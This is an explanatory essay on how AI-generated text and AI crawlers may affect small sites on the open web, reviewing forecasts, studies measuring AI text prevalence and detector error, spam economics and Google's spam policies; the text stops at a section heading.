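# The future of the open web under AI-generated content and automated scraping

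## The open web, its small sites and the forecast that they will retreat

The open web consists of the pages that anyone can read, link to and fetch automatically without an account, payment or permission. Anyone can also publish there without permission, by writing pages in publicly specified formats and putting them on a computer connected to the internet. Many of the sites are small, run by a person, club, volunteer project, local business or small institution with little money or staff to defend them. The opposite is a walled garden, a service whose content people can read only with an account, a subscription, an invitation or an approved program.

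Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, some writers have predicted that generative AI will drive small sites off the open web, either into walled gardens or out of existence. Testing that prediction requires knowing roughly how a page gets from a site to a reader, what that costs, and why site owners have let other people's programs copy their work.

### How a page reaches a reader

When a reader clicks a link to a route description on a walking club's website, the browser sends a request to the computer that stores the club's files. The request travels by HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites share. Both the computer and the program on it that handles requests are called web servers. According to MDN's *What is a web server?*, a page in Mozilla's documentation for web developers, the server must answer every request, either with the file at that address or, if it has none,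 with an error such as "404 Not Found".

If the club saved each route as a finished file, its site is static, and the server sends the file as it stands. A dynamic site builds each page on request. A second program, the application server, takes text from a database and inserts it into a template. Wikipedia works this way, using a few templates and a giant database instead of a separate file for every article. Forums, wikis and online shops usually do too, since their pages change whenever somebody posts or buys something. Sending a stored file takes very little computation, but building a page can take several database searches, and the server does the same work whether a person or a program sent the request.

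A small site costs little to run. MDN's *Publishing your website* gives about $5 to $10 a month for space on a hosting company's server and $5 to $15 a year for a domain name, the site's own address. The total is about $65 to $135 a year, and several services host basic static sites for free. A volunteer can pay that for decades, but a budget that small doesn't cover a bigger server or someone to monitor the existing one.

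### Crawlers and robots.txt

A crawler is a program that fetches many web pages automatically. According to Google's guide to how its search engine works, there is no central register of web pages, so the company's crawler, Googlebot, finds most new pages by following links from pages it has already visited. Site owners can also submit a list of their pages. An algorithm determines which sites Googlebot visits, how often, and how many pages it fetches from each. Google programs Googlebot to avoid overloading sites and to slow down when a server starts to return errors, but HTTP does not require other crawlers to do the same.

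Web crawlers are used for more than search. According to Longpre in *AI crawler wars threaten to make the web more closed for everyone*, Amazon crawls to set competitive prices and Kayak to gather travel listings, while archivists, security monitors, academics and journalists depend on their own crawlers. Companies such as OpenAI now also crawl to collect training data.

Owners have had a way of addressing these programs since 1994, when crawlers overwhelmed the site of a webmaster named Martijn Koster and he came up with robots.txt. It is a plain text file that the owner places at the top level of the site, and three lines are enough:

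```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/index.html
```

The asterisk in the first line means that the rules apply to every crawler without its own entry in the file. In the second line, the owner asks crawlers not to visit any address that begins with /archive/. The third line makes an exception for one page, and it overrides the second there because the rule with the longer matching path takes precedence. To address a single crawler, the owner replaces the asterisk with its name, which the crawler's operator chooses and the crawler is supposed to send with each request.

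A robots.txt file does not block crawlers. *RFC 9309*, the technical standard for robots.txt by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, says that the file's rules "are not a form of access authorization" and advises site owners who need real protection to use something like a password. It also notes that listing a private folder in the file reveals the folder, because anyone can read the file. In a 2024 workshop paper, *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, Gary Illyes of Google says that the scheme runs on an "honor system". He counts over 4 billion hosts that use it and points to firewalls for dealing with crawlers that ignore it.

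### What search engines gave in return

Website owners had a reason to let search engines copy their pages, because search engines sent them visitors. Googlebot downloads the pages, Google analyses them and stores the results in an index, and when somebody types a query, Google shows links to matching pages. A visit to a site through one of these links is called a referral. A newspaper could show the visitor advertisements, and a walking club could attract walkers. AFP's *As AI data scrapers sap websites' revenues, some fight back* (2025) describes the same exchange, in which sites give search engines access and get visibility, traffic and advertising revenue in return.

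Site owners never signed an agreement with Google about crawling. Google takes no payment for crawling a site more often or ranking it higher, and it does not promise to index any given page. Owners put up with this because Google sent them visitors.

The arrangement also distorted what people wrote. *It's the End of the Web as We Know It* (2024), an essay by Judith Donath and the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes Google as an "algorithmic publisher" that filters web pages and amplifies a few, as editors once did. Google cannot read pages as an editor does, so it relies on proxies for quality, such as incoming links. An industry grew up to exploit those proxies, and spammers built networks of sites that link to one another. Honest writers also padded their pages when a rumour spread that time on the page counted towards rank, which may be why online recipes so often begin with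 the cook's reminiscences.

### The forecast in six steps

The writers who expect a retreat each dwell on a different part of the process, and none of them sets it out in full. Put together, their arguments form a chain:

1. AI makes text nearly free, so spam grows, both as whole websites and as posts on other people's.
2. AI firms want data, for training models and for looking things up on a user's behalf, so crawling becomes heavy.
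3. Chatbots and AI summaries answer questions directly, and these answers replace visits.
4. Small sites pay more and gain less.
5. Their owners add walls, move to large platforms or close.
6. What stays public is worse, which drives more people away and starts the round again.

Spam, crawling and lost visits could each push a site behind a wall on their own. A forum can be overrun by fake accounts even if no crawler visits it. The walking club's static site has no comment box for spammers, but it can still lose readers to a chatbot. So the forecast could hold even if the evidence for one cause is weak, and good evidence for one cause does not establish the others.

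Schneier and Donath base their argument on the visits that websites lose to language models. Someone who asks a search engine how to fix a broken headlight gets links to people who explain it. Someone who asks a language model gets the explanation itself, often with no source, and the people who wrote the original instructions lose both audience and income. Schneier and Donath argue that payment from AI companies would not solve this, because it does not scale and because much of the best writing comes from a wish to reach other people. They expect such writers to continue "for small, select audiences", out of the crawlers' reach. Their argument therefore applies to hobbyists as well as newspapers, since people who earn nothing from a page can still care whether anyone reads it. They also expect that, as audiences shrink, AI-written sites designed to influence chatbots' answers will drive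 out good writing, and that later models will be worse for lack of human text to learn from.

Longpre finds it understandable that sites fight back against AI crawlers, but he worries that the barriers also stop everyone else who depends on crawling. He fears that without more care, the web will fill up with "logins, paywalls, and access tolls".

The programmer Thomas Karpiniec argues in *They paved paradise and put up a bunch of slop* (2025) that spam threatens open registration, the practice of letting any stranger create an account and post. He concedes that spammers and bots plagued independent sites long before language models. Owners coped, partly because dull or unpopular sites made poor targets, and partly by using spam filters, phone verification or the free tier of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for other people's websites. They gave up some independence with each of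 these measures. He argues that language models upset the balance because they cheaply produce unique messages that nobody can tell from a person's. (Email is a precedent, since spam made it hard to run a small mail server.) His example is a shop's chat window that apparently made each customer's computer solve a puzzle before sending a message, to slow down bots. On his nine-year-old laptop this took up to two minutes a message.

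Karpiniec sees three replacements for open registration. Sites can accept logins from Facebook, Microsoft or GitHub, which have the staff to catch spammers, but then the site depends on those companies and they learn who signed up. Sites can charge a small fee, as the forum Something Awful has long done, because spammers will seldom pay two dollars. Or they can admit people by invitation. The forum lobste.rs does this and publishes the tree of who invited whom, though its moderators still catch the occasional spammer. He thinks established communities will hold out longest, because years of links between members who are probably human make new bots easier to spot. By his account, new sites will be hit hardest because they have no such history.

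Alex Pareene's Defector essay, *The Last Page Of The Internet*, is about Reddit, the discussion site that absorbed many of the web's niche message boards and became, mostly by accident, a store of useful advice. He predicts "informed discussion behind locked doors", on the chat service Discord and in private forums, while machine-written text that only resembles information fills the public web. Looking for an honest product review will then be like looking for an illegal sports stream. A short response on the blog Pixel Envy, *The Web Is Evolving and Worsening*, says this has partly come true. Its writer has to use so many special search operators that Google asks him to confirm he is not a robot. He welcomes private communities, but only alongside a public web.

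Anil Dash, a technologist who has served several internet nonprofits as a volunteer, adviser or board member, makes the broadest forecast and the only one with a date. In *Endgame for the Open Web*, Dash (2026) expects the events of 2026 to settle whether the open web survives in its present form. Like the others, he describes bots, missing visits and publishers behind paywalls, which he says leave only AI-generated "slop" in public view. He extends the argument beyond web pages to open-source projects, which turn away new contributors because automated code submissions swamp the maintainers, and to social platforms, where companies close the interfaces through which researchers studied them.

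### A retreat that began before ChatGPT

Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of Kickstarter, described people withdrawing from public view online as early as May 2019, in *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet* (Strickler, 2019). He borrowed the novelist Liu Cixin's image of a forest that is silent at night because its animals are hiding from predators. Strickler's predators were advertising, tracking, trolling and hype, and people hid from them in newsletters, podcasts, Slack channels and invite-only message boards. He first sent the essay to a private list of 500 people. He also described a version of the forecast's last step, warning that people who leave give up their influence over the big public channels, where those who remain still reach nearly as large an audience.

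Strickler described people leaving mass platforms such as Facebook and Twitter for their own comfort, while the later writers fear that sites will close their doors because they cannot afford to keep them open. Strickler also counts podcasts among the refuges, whereas Dash considers them an open format that Apple, Spotify and Netflix are closing.

Others also date the decline to before AI. In *Two Approaches to Saving The Web. Only One Works* (2025), Battelle, a veteran of advertising-funded publishing, writes that the open web has been shrinking for more than a decade. He blames social media for the decline and says generative AI is completing it. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology-policy site Techdirt, writes about amateurs rather than publishers. In Techdirt's *AI Might Be Our Best Shot At Taking Back The Open Web* (2026), he recalls learning to build pages in the 1990s by copying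 the source of pages he admired. Then web design became too complicated to tinker with in an afternoon, and social platforms offered a bigger audience for no effort. He thinks the platforms did more damage than the complexity.

### Who is to blame, and what to do

Karpiniec and Dash blame different people in the AI industry. Karpiniec does not blame the researchers who invented language models, since algorithms are "simply knowledge", but does blame the "LLM maximalists" who push the models into every product. Dash blames the owners and financiers of the largest technology companies, who he says don't need to conspire because they all want the same thing.

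Masnick reverses cause and effect, arguing in an earlier essay, Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025), that the walls built to stop AI are themselves closing the web. He accepts that a site may refuse bulk collection for training, but objects when it also refuses a tool that opens one page at a user's request, as his own editing software does when it checks his articles against their sources. He notes that Reddit told the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that preserves old web pages, that it would block the Archive's crawler because it feared AI firms were using the Archive to get content Reddit wanted to license. He expects the largest companies to pay for access while researchers, small firms and ordinary users go without. Several readers commented that Techdirt was blaming the victims, since crawlers were overloading their servers and they had no other defence.

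Dash also mentions publishers blocking the Internet Archive, but he counts it as harm that the bots caused. Much of the disagreement over remedies depends on whether such barriers are seen as a result of scraping, which calls for restraining the crawlers and the companies behind them, or as the main problem, which calls for site owners to stop building them. Tori Noble, writing on Techdirt in June 2026, sees a threat from both publishers and big technology companies, and acknowledges that AI bots can slow a site or knock it offline.

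These writers therefore propose different responses. Schneier and Donath want search engines to connect writers with readers again, platforms to pay moderators and enforce copyright against AI firms for a reasonable time, and AI developers to protect the web they draw their material from. Masnick would rather look for new business models and better attribution that keep pages open to every kind of program. Karpiniec offers no solution and says people will have to make do. Dash asks readers to support the Internet Archive, Wikipedia and similar institutions, and to press for better policy, outside Washington if necessary.

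Masnick and Dash even disagree about whether AI could help. Masnick had a coding agent, a program that writes and tests software from a description, build him a working video-conferencing system on a Saturday he mostly spent putting up a fence. He concludes that such tools could let amateurs build their own parts of the web again. Dash, replying two days after Masnick's essay appeared, doubts that tools the big companies own and operate can weaken those companies' control. But he accepts that the communities that built the web might still build a "good AI" of their own.

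## How much of the web AI now writes

In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Studies from 2025 and 2026 report figures from 10% to 74%, but they disagree less than that range suggests because the researchers counted different things.

The lowest figure is from the Pew Research Center, whose *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of the English-language pages sampled from July 2026. The highest is from Ahrefs, a search-marketing software company, which reported in 2025 that 74% of 900,000 new pages contained some AI text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share at about 24% of pages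 in all languages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 35% of new pages, and Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates half of new articles. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classifies whole websites instead of pages, looking for those where AI wrote most or all of the text.

| Study | What the researchers counted | What they treated as AI | Share |
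|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Written or substantially edited by AI | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Those dated after ChatGPT's release | Written or substantially edited by AI | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with enough text, August 2026 | Generated or edited by AI | About 24% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | Generated by AI or written with its help | About 35% |
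| Graphite | New English articles, early 2025 to March 2026 | Mainly generated by AI | About 50% |
| Ahrefs | New pages, 2025 | Any AI text | 74% |
| Ahrefs | New pages, 2025 | Nothing but AI text | 2.5% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in early 2026 | Most or all of the site's text | 20.9% |

### Old pages, new pages and edited pages

Several of these studies use Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the public web about once a month and publishes the copies. Each snapshot holds whatever was online at the time, including pages that people wrote in 2009. The AI-written share of everything online, called prevalence, therefore stays well below the AI-written share of recent pages while old pages remain up.

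In Pew Research Center's sample, 10% of all pages showed signs of AI writing, compared with 35% of those published since November 2022. The 35% figure is less reliable because only 10 to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, according to Pew's methodology. Blog posts and news stories tend to have one, while a plumber's price list usually doesn't, so the dated pages don't fairly represent the rest.

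Dolezal and colleagues drew 33 monthly samples, from August 2022 to May 2025, from the Internet Archive's collection. They dated each page by its oldest saved copy, so a page counted as new in the month the Archive first found it. They took the longest paragraph from each English page, discarded those under 100 words, and ran the rest through a commercial AI detector made by Pangram. The AI share rose from about zero before ChatGPT to roughly 35%. The true figure for new pages may be somewhat higher, because the Archive sometimes finds a page long after it was published.

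Graphite, a search-marketing firm, looked only at articles and listicles. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the firm ran three commercial AI detectors on 55,400 English pages from Common Crawl, each with at least 100 words and a publication date between January 2020 and March 2026. The sample leaves out contact pages, product listings and forum threads, and articles are an obvious thing to ask a chatbot for, so Graphite's AI share is unsurprisingly higher than the share for new pages in general.

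Estimates of how much of the web AI writes depend heavily on the definition. Of the 900,000 pages in the Ahrefs sample, 74% contained some AI text and 2.5% contained only AI text. The 74% includes pages that a person wrote and a chatbot tidied in one paragraph. Neither figure is comparable to Graphite's 50%, which covers articles written mainly by AI, whether or not a person edited them. He and Govindan used another definition. They wanted to exclude sites whose owners only polish their own writing with AI, so they tested their classifier on 328 sites whose human text had been rewritten by language models. It wrongly flagged no more than three in any trial.

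Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI text in August 2026, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English. The second figure is less certain, ranging from 13.3% to 18.4% under different reasonable assumptions, but the share was higher for English-only pages under all of them.

Studies that use Common Crawl miss everything its crawler can't open, including pages behind logins and sites that block it. If people who write their own pages start blocking crawlers at a higher rate than people who generate them, the AI share of the archive will rise even if the AI share of the web stays the same.

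### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

Nobody can see who wrote a page, so all these studies rely on a detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether a language model was involved. Detectors make mistakes in both directions. A detector's sensitivity is the fraction of AI-written pages that it flags. Its specificity is the fraction of human-written pages that it leaves unflagged, so a detector with a specificity of 0.99 wrongly flags one human page in a hundred. The pages it flags are a mixture of AI pages it caught and human pages it got wrong:

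flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the standard correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of pages. The true share could then be quite different, depending on its error rates:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 10.1% |
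| 0.72 | 0.99 | 12.7% |
| 0.72 | 0.955 | 8.1% |
| 0.36 | 0.99 | 25.7% |

Visokay and colleagues tested Open Pangram, a detector that Pangram released for anyone to run. It caught 72% of the AI-written texts in a standard English test collection and only 36% of those in other languages. It also wrongly flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing machine-written text.

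False alarms matter most when AI text is rare, because a detector then has more human pages to misclassify. In an example from He and Govindan, AI dominates 5% of sites, and a detector catches all of them but also flags 1% of the human-written sites. About one in six flagged sites would then be human-written.

The formula fails if the error rates come from the wrong kind of text. On old pages that mixed English with another language, Open Pangram's false alarms reached 28.5%. With that rate and a flagged share of 10%, the formula gives a negative number. Visokay and colleagues therefore let the error rates vary with a page's language, length, type of domain and position in the web's network of links. They used 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, and measured false alarms on the 30 snapshots from before 2022. To check that these alarms were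 false, they ran Pangram's newer commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

Measuring how much AI text a detector misses is harder, since nobody has a collection of live web pages known to be AI-written. The researchers instead used test collections of known AI text, much of it from older models. They combined this evidence in a statistical model, which gave an estimated AI-written share of 23.6% for August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9 to 24.4%.

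That interval understates the uncertainty. A detector may flag more pages because AI text has spread or because it is mistaking more human writing for AI text, and no pages from after 2021 are certain to be human, so there is nothing to check it against. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors' accuracy changed once, at the start of 2022, and then stayed constant. Fifteen versions of the model that share this assumption give estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A version with no change in accuracy gives 27.7% but fits the data much worse. In a small pilot, the researchers let specificity (the share of human text correctly identified as human) drift over time, and the final level ranged from 9% to 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.

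The estimate rests mostly on one detector, Open Pangram. English pages were also checked with Binoculars, which works differently, by measuring how predictable a text is to a language model. Binoculars flagged only 8 to 13% of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, so it does little to confirm the estimate.

He and Govindan observed more directly how Binoculars falls behind newer models. Their method uses it to score 15 pages from each site, then classifies the site from the spread of scores, which evens out mistakes on single pages. The method missed about 2% of AI-dominated sites made with older models and wrongly flagged 0.12% of human ones. But after the website-building service Wix overhauled its AI site builder in September 2026, the method recognised none of the 67 sites that the researchers generated with the new version. It also detected none of the sites written by GPT-6 Sol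 and Claude Opus 5.5.

Pangram's commercial detector identified all 67 Wix sites, but classifying 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. The study kept Binoculars and treats its results as lower bounds. The measured share of AI-dominated sites rose from 2.0% of those first archived in late 2022 to 25.0% of those first archived in the first half of 2025. The odd dip that followed is probably also due to newer models.

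### One detector, two answers

Pew put the AI-written share at 10% and Visokay and colleagues put it at 24%, although both ran Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages collected a few weeks apart. The gap is wider for English pages, the only ones Pew sampled, because Visokay and colleagues found 32.8% for English.

The correction for detector errors can't explain this. Pew made no correction, but it reports that Open Pangram flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. At that false-positive rate, the detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI pages to report a share of 10% when the true share was 33%.

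Much of the gap comes from which pages each team kept. Pew Research Center took 10,000 random English pages from each of 49 snapshots and ran the detector on their body text, however short. Visokay and colleagues first removed menus, footers and other standard text, then discarded every page with fewer than 500 characters left (about 80 English words). In the archive, 58% of pages met this minimum. The rest included login screens and navigation pages, which have little text a chatbot could have written. If the same fraction of English pages met the minimum, and none of the discarded ones contained AI text, then 32.8% of the remaining pages would be about 19% of all English pages.

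Visokay and colleagues estimate that their detector would flag 13 to 19% of English pages without this filtering. They say this range "brackets" Pew's result, but Pew's 10% lies below it, so something else must also contribute to the difference. One likely cause is that Pew's text still contained menus and footers, whose older, human-written words can hide an AI-written paragraph. Pew also chose its own cut-off for how strong the signs of AI had to be, to match a commercial Pangram model. Its false-alarm rate was much lower than the 4.5% in the other study, but a stricter cut-off usually also misses more AI text.

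Pew's 10% therefore describes all the English pages a crawler can open, including those with almost nothing on them. For pages with something to read, better estimates are 24% overall and about a third in English, though both depend heavily on a single detector.

### Why the total can climb while the new share stands still

Graphite found that 36% of new articles were written mainly by AI within a year of ChatGPT's release, and 48% within two years. The share has stayed at about half since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found instead that the prevalence of AI writing has grown faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year, up from 4.6 points a year between February 2023 and January 2025.

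These results can both be right, because one describes new articles and the other describes everything online. Suppose a fifth of the web each year is new pages, and AI writes half of them. If AI text starts at 10% of the web, it rises by 0.2 × (50 − 10), or 8 percentage points, in the first year. AI's share of the whole web then keeps rising toward half, even though its share of new pages stays the same.

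The example can't produce a lasting acceleration. Once prevalence reaches 24%, the same new pages add only 0.2 × (50 − 24), or about 5 points a year. The AI share of new articles was still climbing in 2023 and 2024, which would explain part of the measured speed-up. The rest needs another explanation. The AI share may still be rising on pages that Graphite left out, such as product descriptions and service pages. Visokay and colleagues also count pages that AI only edited, so an increase in AI editing would raise their figure but not Graphite's. Or the detector's accuracy may have changed again, contrary to their assumption.

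Growth also accelerated in Pew's data. The flagged share of .com pages rose from 3.8% in the first half of 2024 to 5.5% a year later and 9.4% a year after that. Pew used the same detector, so this isn't independent evidence. Bestvater and colleagues at Pew also counted em dashes, which doesn't require a detector. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, they found 4.6 per 10,000 words in late 2024 and 11.2 in the first half of 2026. The increase fits a recent surge in AI writing, although newer models may simply use more em dashes than older ones did.

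### Where the AI text sits

Visokay and colleagues also examined where on the web the text appears. They ranked domains by PageRank, a score that depends on how many other domains link to a site and how well linked those domains are, and divided the ranking into six tiers. The top tier contains 0.001% of domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and Harvard. The two lowest tiers contain 99% of domains and 70.5% of the pages with enough text to study. Sites in these two tiers include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon.

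In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the top tier contained AI text. The share rose with each lower tier, reaching 27.5% in the lowest. Adjusting for language, page length and type of domain barely changes these figures, to 11.1% in the top tier and 26.7% in the lowest.

The two lowest tiers supplied 78.8% of the increase in AI text since December 2021. They would have supplied about 70% if AI text had spread evenly, because they contain most of the pages. With the mix of pages held constant, the AI share rose by 24 percentage points in the two lowest tiers and by 16 in the others.

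The type of domain makes a bigger difference. AI text was on 29.5% of .com pages, 14.6% of .org pages, 6.1% of .edu pages and 5.8% of .gov pages. American universities and government bodies run most .edu and .gov sites. Adjusting for differences in page language, length and popularity only narrows the gap between .com and .gov from 23.6 to 18.9 percentage points. Pew's uncorrected figures for the first half of 2026 are much lower, at 9.4% for .com, 4.6% for .org and about 1% each for .edu and .gov, but the .com share is still the highest by a wide margin.

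These estimates don't cover social media. Common Crawl doesn't reach many of the large platforms, and detectors are unreliable on text as short as a typical post or comment.

### Small sites are not always human-written

The least-linked tier of sites has the most AI text. This tier consists of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, so some of the web's AI text comes from small sites. The writers who expect a retreat mostly picture small sites instead as places where people write for themselves, until AI text from elsewhere crowds them out.

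AI-dominated sites are more often commercial than other sites. He and Govindan used a language model to sort sites by purpose and found that personal and organisational sites made up only 2% of the AI-dominated ones, compared with 20% of the others. The AI-dominated sites included many local businesses, such as plumbers, heating contractors and mental-health clinics, whose sites often contain little more than contact details and an appointment form. In their Common Crawl sample, 79.6% of AI-dominated sites were published with a clear financial motive, compared with 59.9% of the rest. He and Govindan suggest that people with personal sites may not want to risk their reputation, or may have no reason to generate text.

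Small sites and human-written sites overlap, but they are not the same. A plumber who has a chatbot write twenty pages about blocked drains runs a small site, and a search engine that promoted sites for being small would promote that one too. The pages least likely to contain AI text belong to universities and governments, which are large institutions.

A site's age doesn't reliably show whether its text is AI-written either. He and Govindan studied 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release. On 14.0% of them, the newer text looked clearly more machine-written. When they shuffled the pages' dates at random, only about 1% of sites showed such a change. One site about employee benefits kept the same author's name and topics, but its posts became shorter and more formulaic.

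Other old web addresses have changed owners or purpose. CGS.org belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, in 1997, and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from the weather to tattoos. HackySackGame.com had only a placeholder page in 2013 and later published advice about injuries. These sites also appear in search results, where readers have little reason to suspect that the domain name predates the site's current writer.

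Counting domains can also make one publisher look like many small ones. He and Govindan found 18 AI-dominated sites that sent their advertising income to a single Google account, so one person may be behind them all. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to an invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Together the sites had published more than 290,000 posts.

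### What AI text changes, and what it apparently doesn't

The forecast's last step is that the public web gets worse. Dolezal and colleagues tested six versions of this prediction. They first surveyed 853 American adults, with about 300 answering whether they agreed with each version. Then they measured the same features in their monthly samples of new pages and checked whether each rose or fell with the amount of AI text. A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

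| The fear | What the researchers measured | Adults who agreed | Correlation with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become less varied | How similar pages are in meaning | 60.9% | 0.47 (significant) |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 72.0% | 0.56 (significant) |
| Factual errors become more common | Share of checked claims that proved false | 75.1% | −0.19 |
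| Pages stop linking to sources | Number of links per 1,000 words | 69.9% | −0.12 |
| Text becomes longer and emptier | How far a computer can compress the text | 60.7% | −0.02 |
| Individual styles disappear | How similar pages are in their letter patterns | 83.0% | 0.24 |

Only the first two effects were statistically significant. In a direct comparison, pages that the detector linked to AI were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other pages were, though similarity was low in both groups (0.070 and 0.053, where identical texts score 1). The difference in tone was larger, with a positivity score of 0.70 for pages linked to AI and 0.34 for the others.

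It's less clear that AI caused these differences. AI-dominated sites are more often commercial, and plumbers' websites are likely to sound cheerful and to resemble one another more than personal blogs do, whoever writes them. These tests didn't compare AI-written and human-written pages of the same kind, so they can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of who uses it. The monthly correlations have a similar problem, because anything else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with the amount of AI text.

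The share of false claims did not rise with the amount of AI text, which is the most surprising result given how often chatbots make things up. The share fell slightly, but by too little to distinguish from chance. To measure it, the researchers used a language model to pick out up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 paid checkers looked for evidence for or against them.

This is only slightly reassuring. With 33 months of data, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.34 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest rise in errors. The checkers could also mark a claim as having too little evidence to judge, and these claims didn't count as false. A page of plausible but unverifiable claims would therefore do well on this test, as would an accurate but useless page.

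The finding on style is also less settled than the table suggests. The researchers compared pages by their three-character sequences, a crude measure of style. Pew instead looked for particular habits in pages published since ChatGPT's release. It found 63% more Oxford commas in 2026 than in 2023, and more than twice as many uses of words that chatbots favour, such as "delve" and "testament". Many pages can come to share a few habits like these without their three-character sequences becoming much more alike, so the 83% of adults who think that online writing is losing its individual voices may have noticed a change that this test couldn't detect.

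## How cheap text becomes spam, and what it costs other sites

AI text isn't necessarily spam, and people were producing spam long before language models. Google defines web spam by the publisher's intent to deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring something prominently. By that definition, a company that pays freelancers to write 5,000 near-identical pages about steam valves, purely to rank in search results, is a spammer, while a retired engineer who has a chatbot tidy her notes on valves is not. A Google spokesperson also told Axios that not all content created with AI is spam. The share of the web that is AI-generated is therefore not an estimate of how much of it is spam. Language models did, however, make spam cheaper to produce.

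### When a spam page pays

A page is worth publishing to a spammer when

expected visits × revenue per visit > cost of writing + cost of hosting

The revenue can come from advertisements, commissions or sales of the spammer's own product. Expected visits are an average over many similar pages, so the figure can be below one.

Suppose a visit earns half a cent, a cheap freelancer charges $5 a page, a language model writes one for 0.2 cents, and hosting costs 0.1 cents over the page's life. The freelancer's page then breaks even at about 1,000 visits and the model's page at 0.6. This result doesn't depend much on the exact values assumed.

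| Topic | Expected visits | Revenue | Profit if a freelancer writes it | Profit if a model writes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpening a kitchen knife | 5,000 | $25.00 | $20.00 | $25.00 |
| Getting wax off a brass candlestick | 200 | $1.00 | −$4.00 | $1.00 |
| A fault code on one discontinued dishwasher | 2 | $0.01 | −$4.99 | $0.007 |

Nobody would have paid a writer for the dishwasher page, but a million pages like it would now earn $7,000. The knife page was already profitable, so cheap text matters most for obscure topics, where the only existing page may be one a hobbyist wrote for free.

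*Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 2023 case in which the marketer Jake Ward took the list of pages on Exceljet, a site of spreadsheet tutorials, and used AI to publish about 1,800 articles on the same topics for a startup called Causal. Ward claimed 3.6 million visits, or 2,000 an article. Human-written articles can cost "hundreds of dollars" each, according to Graphite. At $200 each, the set would have cost $360,000, far more than the $18,000 it would have earned at half a cent a visit. Ward publicised the scheme in late November. By mid-December, Causal's traffic was down to 190,000 visits, from about 610,000 in early October.

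A search engine can lower the left side of the inequality by hiding spam pages, but when text is cheap, it has to hide a much larger share of them to make spam unprofitable. Hiding 80% of the freelancer's knife pages would wipe out the profit on them, but a filter would have to hide more than 99.7% of the AI-written candlestick pages to do the same. Penalizing the whole site deters spammers more, because they also lose the pages that the filter missed, but it does more damage if the search engine misjudges the site.

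### Google's rule against mass production

Google used to forbid "automatically generated content", and in April 2022 its search advocate John Mueller said this included text from machine-learning tools. In February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google published guidance that allowed AI text unless its main purpose was to manipulate rankings. By then a publisher could disguise machine-written text with a little human editing, so a rule about automation was hard to apply.

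In March 2024 Google replaced an earlier policy with one against "scaled content abuse". Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines this as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users, whether people, programs or both produce them. The policy's current examples include using AI to generate many pages that add nothing for users, stitching together text from other sites, and creating several sites to hide the scale of the operation. Google also banned buying expired domains to exploit their old reputations, for example by putting casino pages on a primary school's former domain.

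Google has to infer a publisher's purpose, and who wrote the text, from the pages themselves. Rijo notes that it has never published a page count or publishing rate that would trigger the policy. Most enforcement is automatic. A machine-learning system called SpamBrain demotes sites without telling their owners. Google's staff can also penalize a site by hand, which is called a manual action, and the owner then gets a notice and can appeal. Under Google's advertising rules, pages that break the spam policies may not carry its advertisements either. A spammer can therefore lose both visits and the revenue from each visit, which are the two terms on the left side of the inequality.

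Google released four spam updates between January and early October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*. It seldom says what an update is for. Its official notice for the August update, *August 2026 spam update* (2026), gives the dates (August 18 to 21) and the worldwide scope, but no target. Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, relays reports that the update caught mass-generated AI pages.

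Lily Ray, the search consultant in Rijo's headline, says that mass-produced AI content was the most common factor in the penalties she examined this year. Rijo points out that she sells help to penalised companies. Her sample includes only sites that Google has penalised, so it can't show how many similar sites avoided penalties. In November, Google released a "core update", a broader change to its rankings. *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) compares it to Panda, Google's 2011 campaign against content farms, and describes losses in folders and subdomains full of templated pages.

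### How much AI text reaches the results

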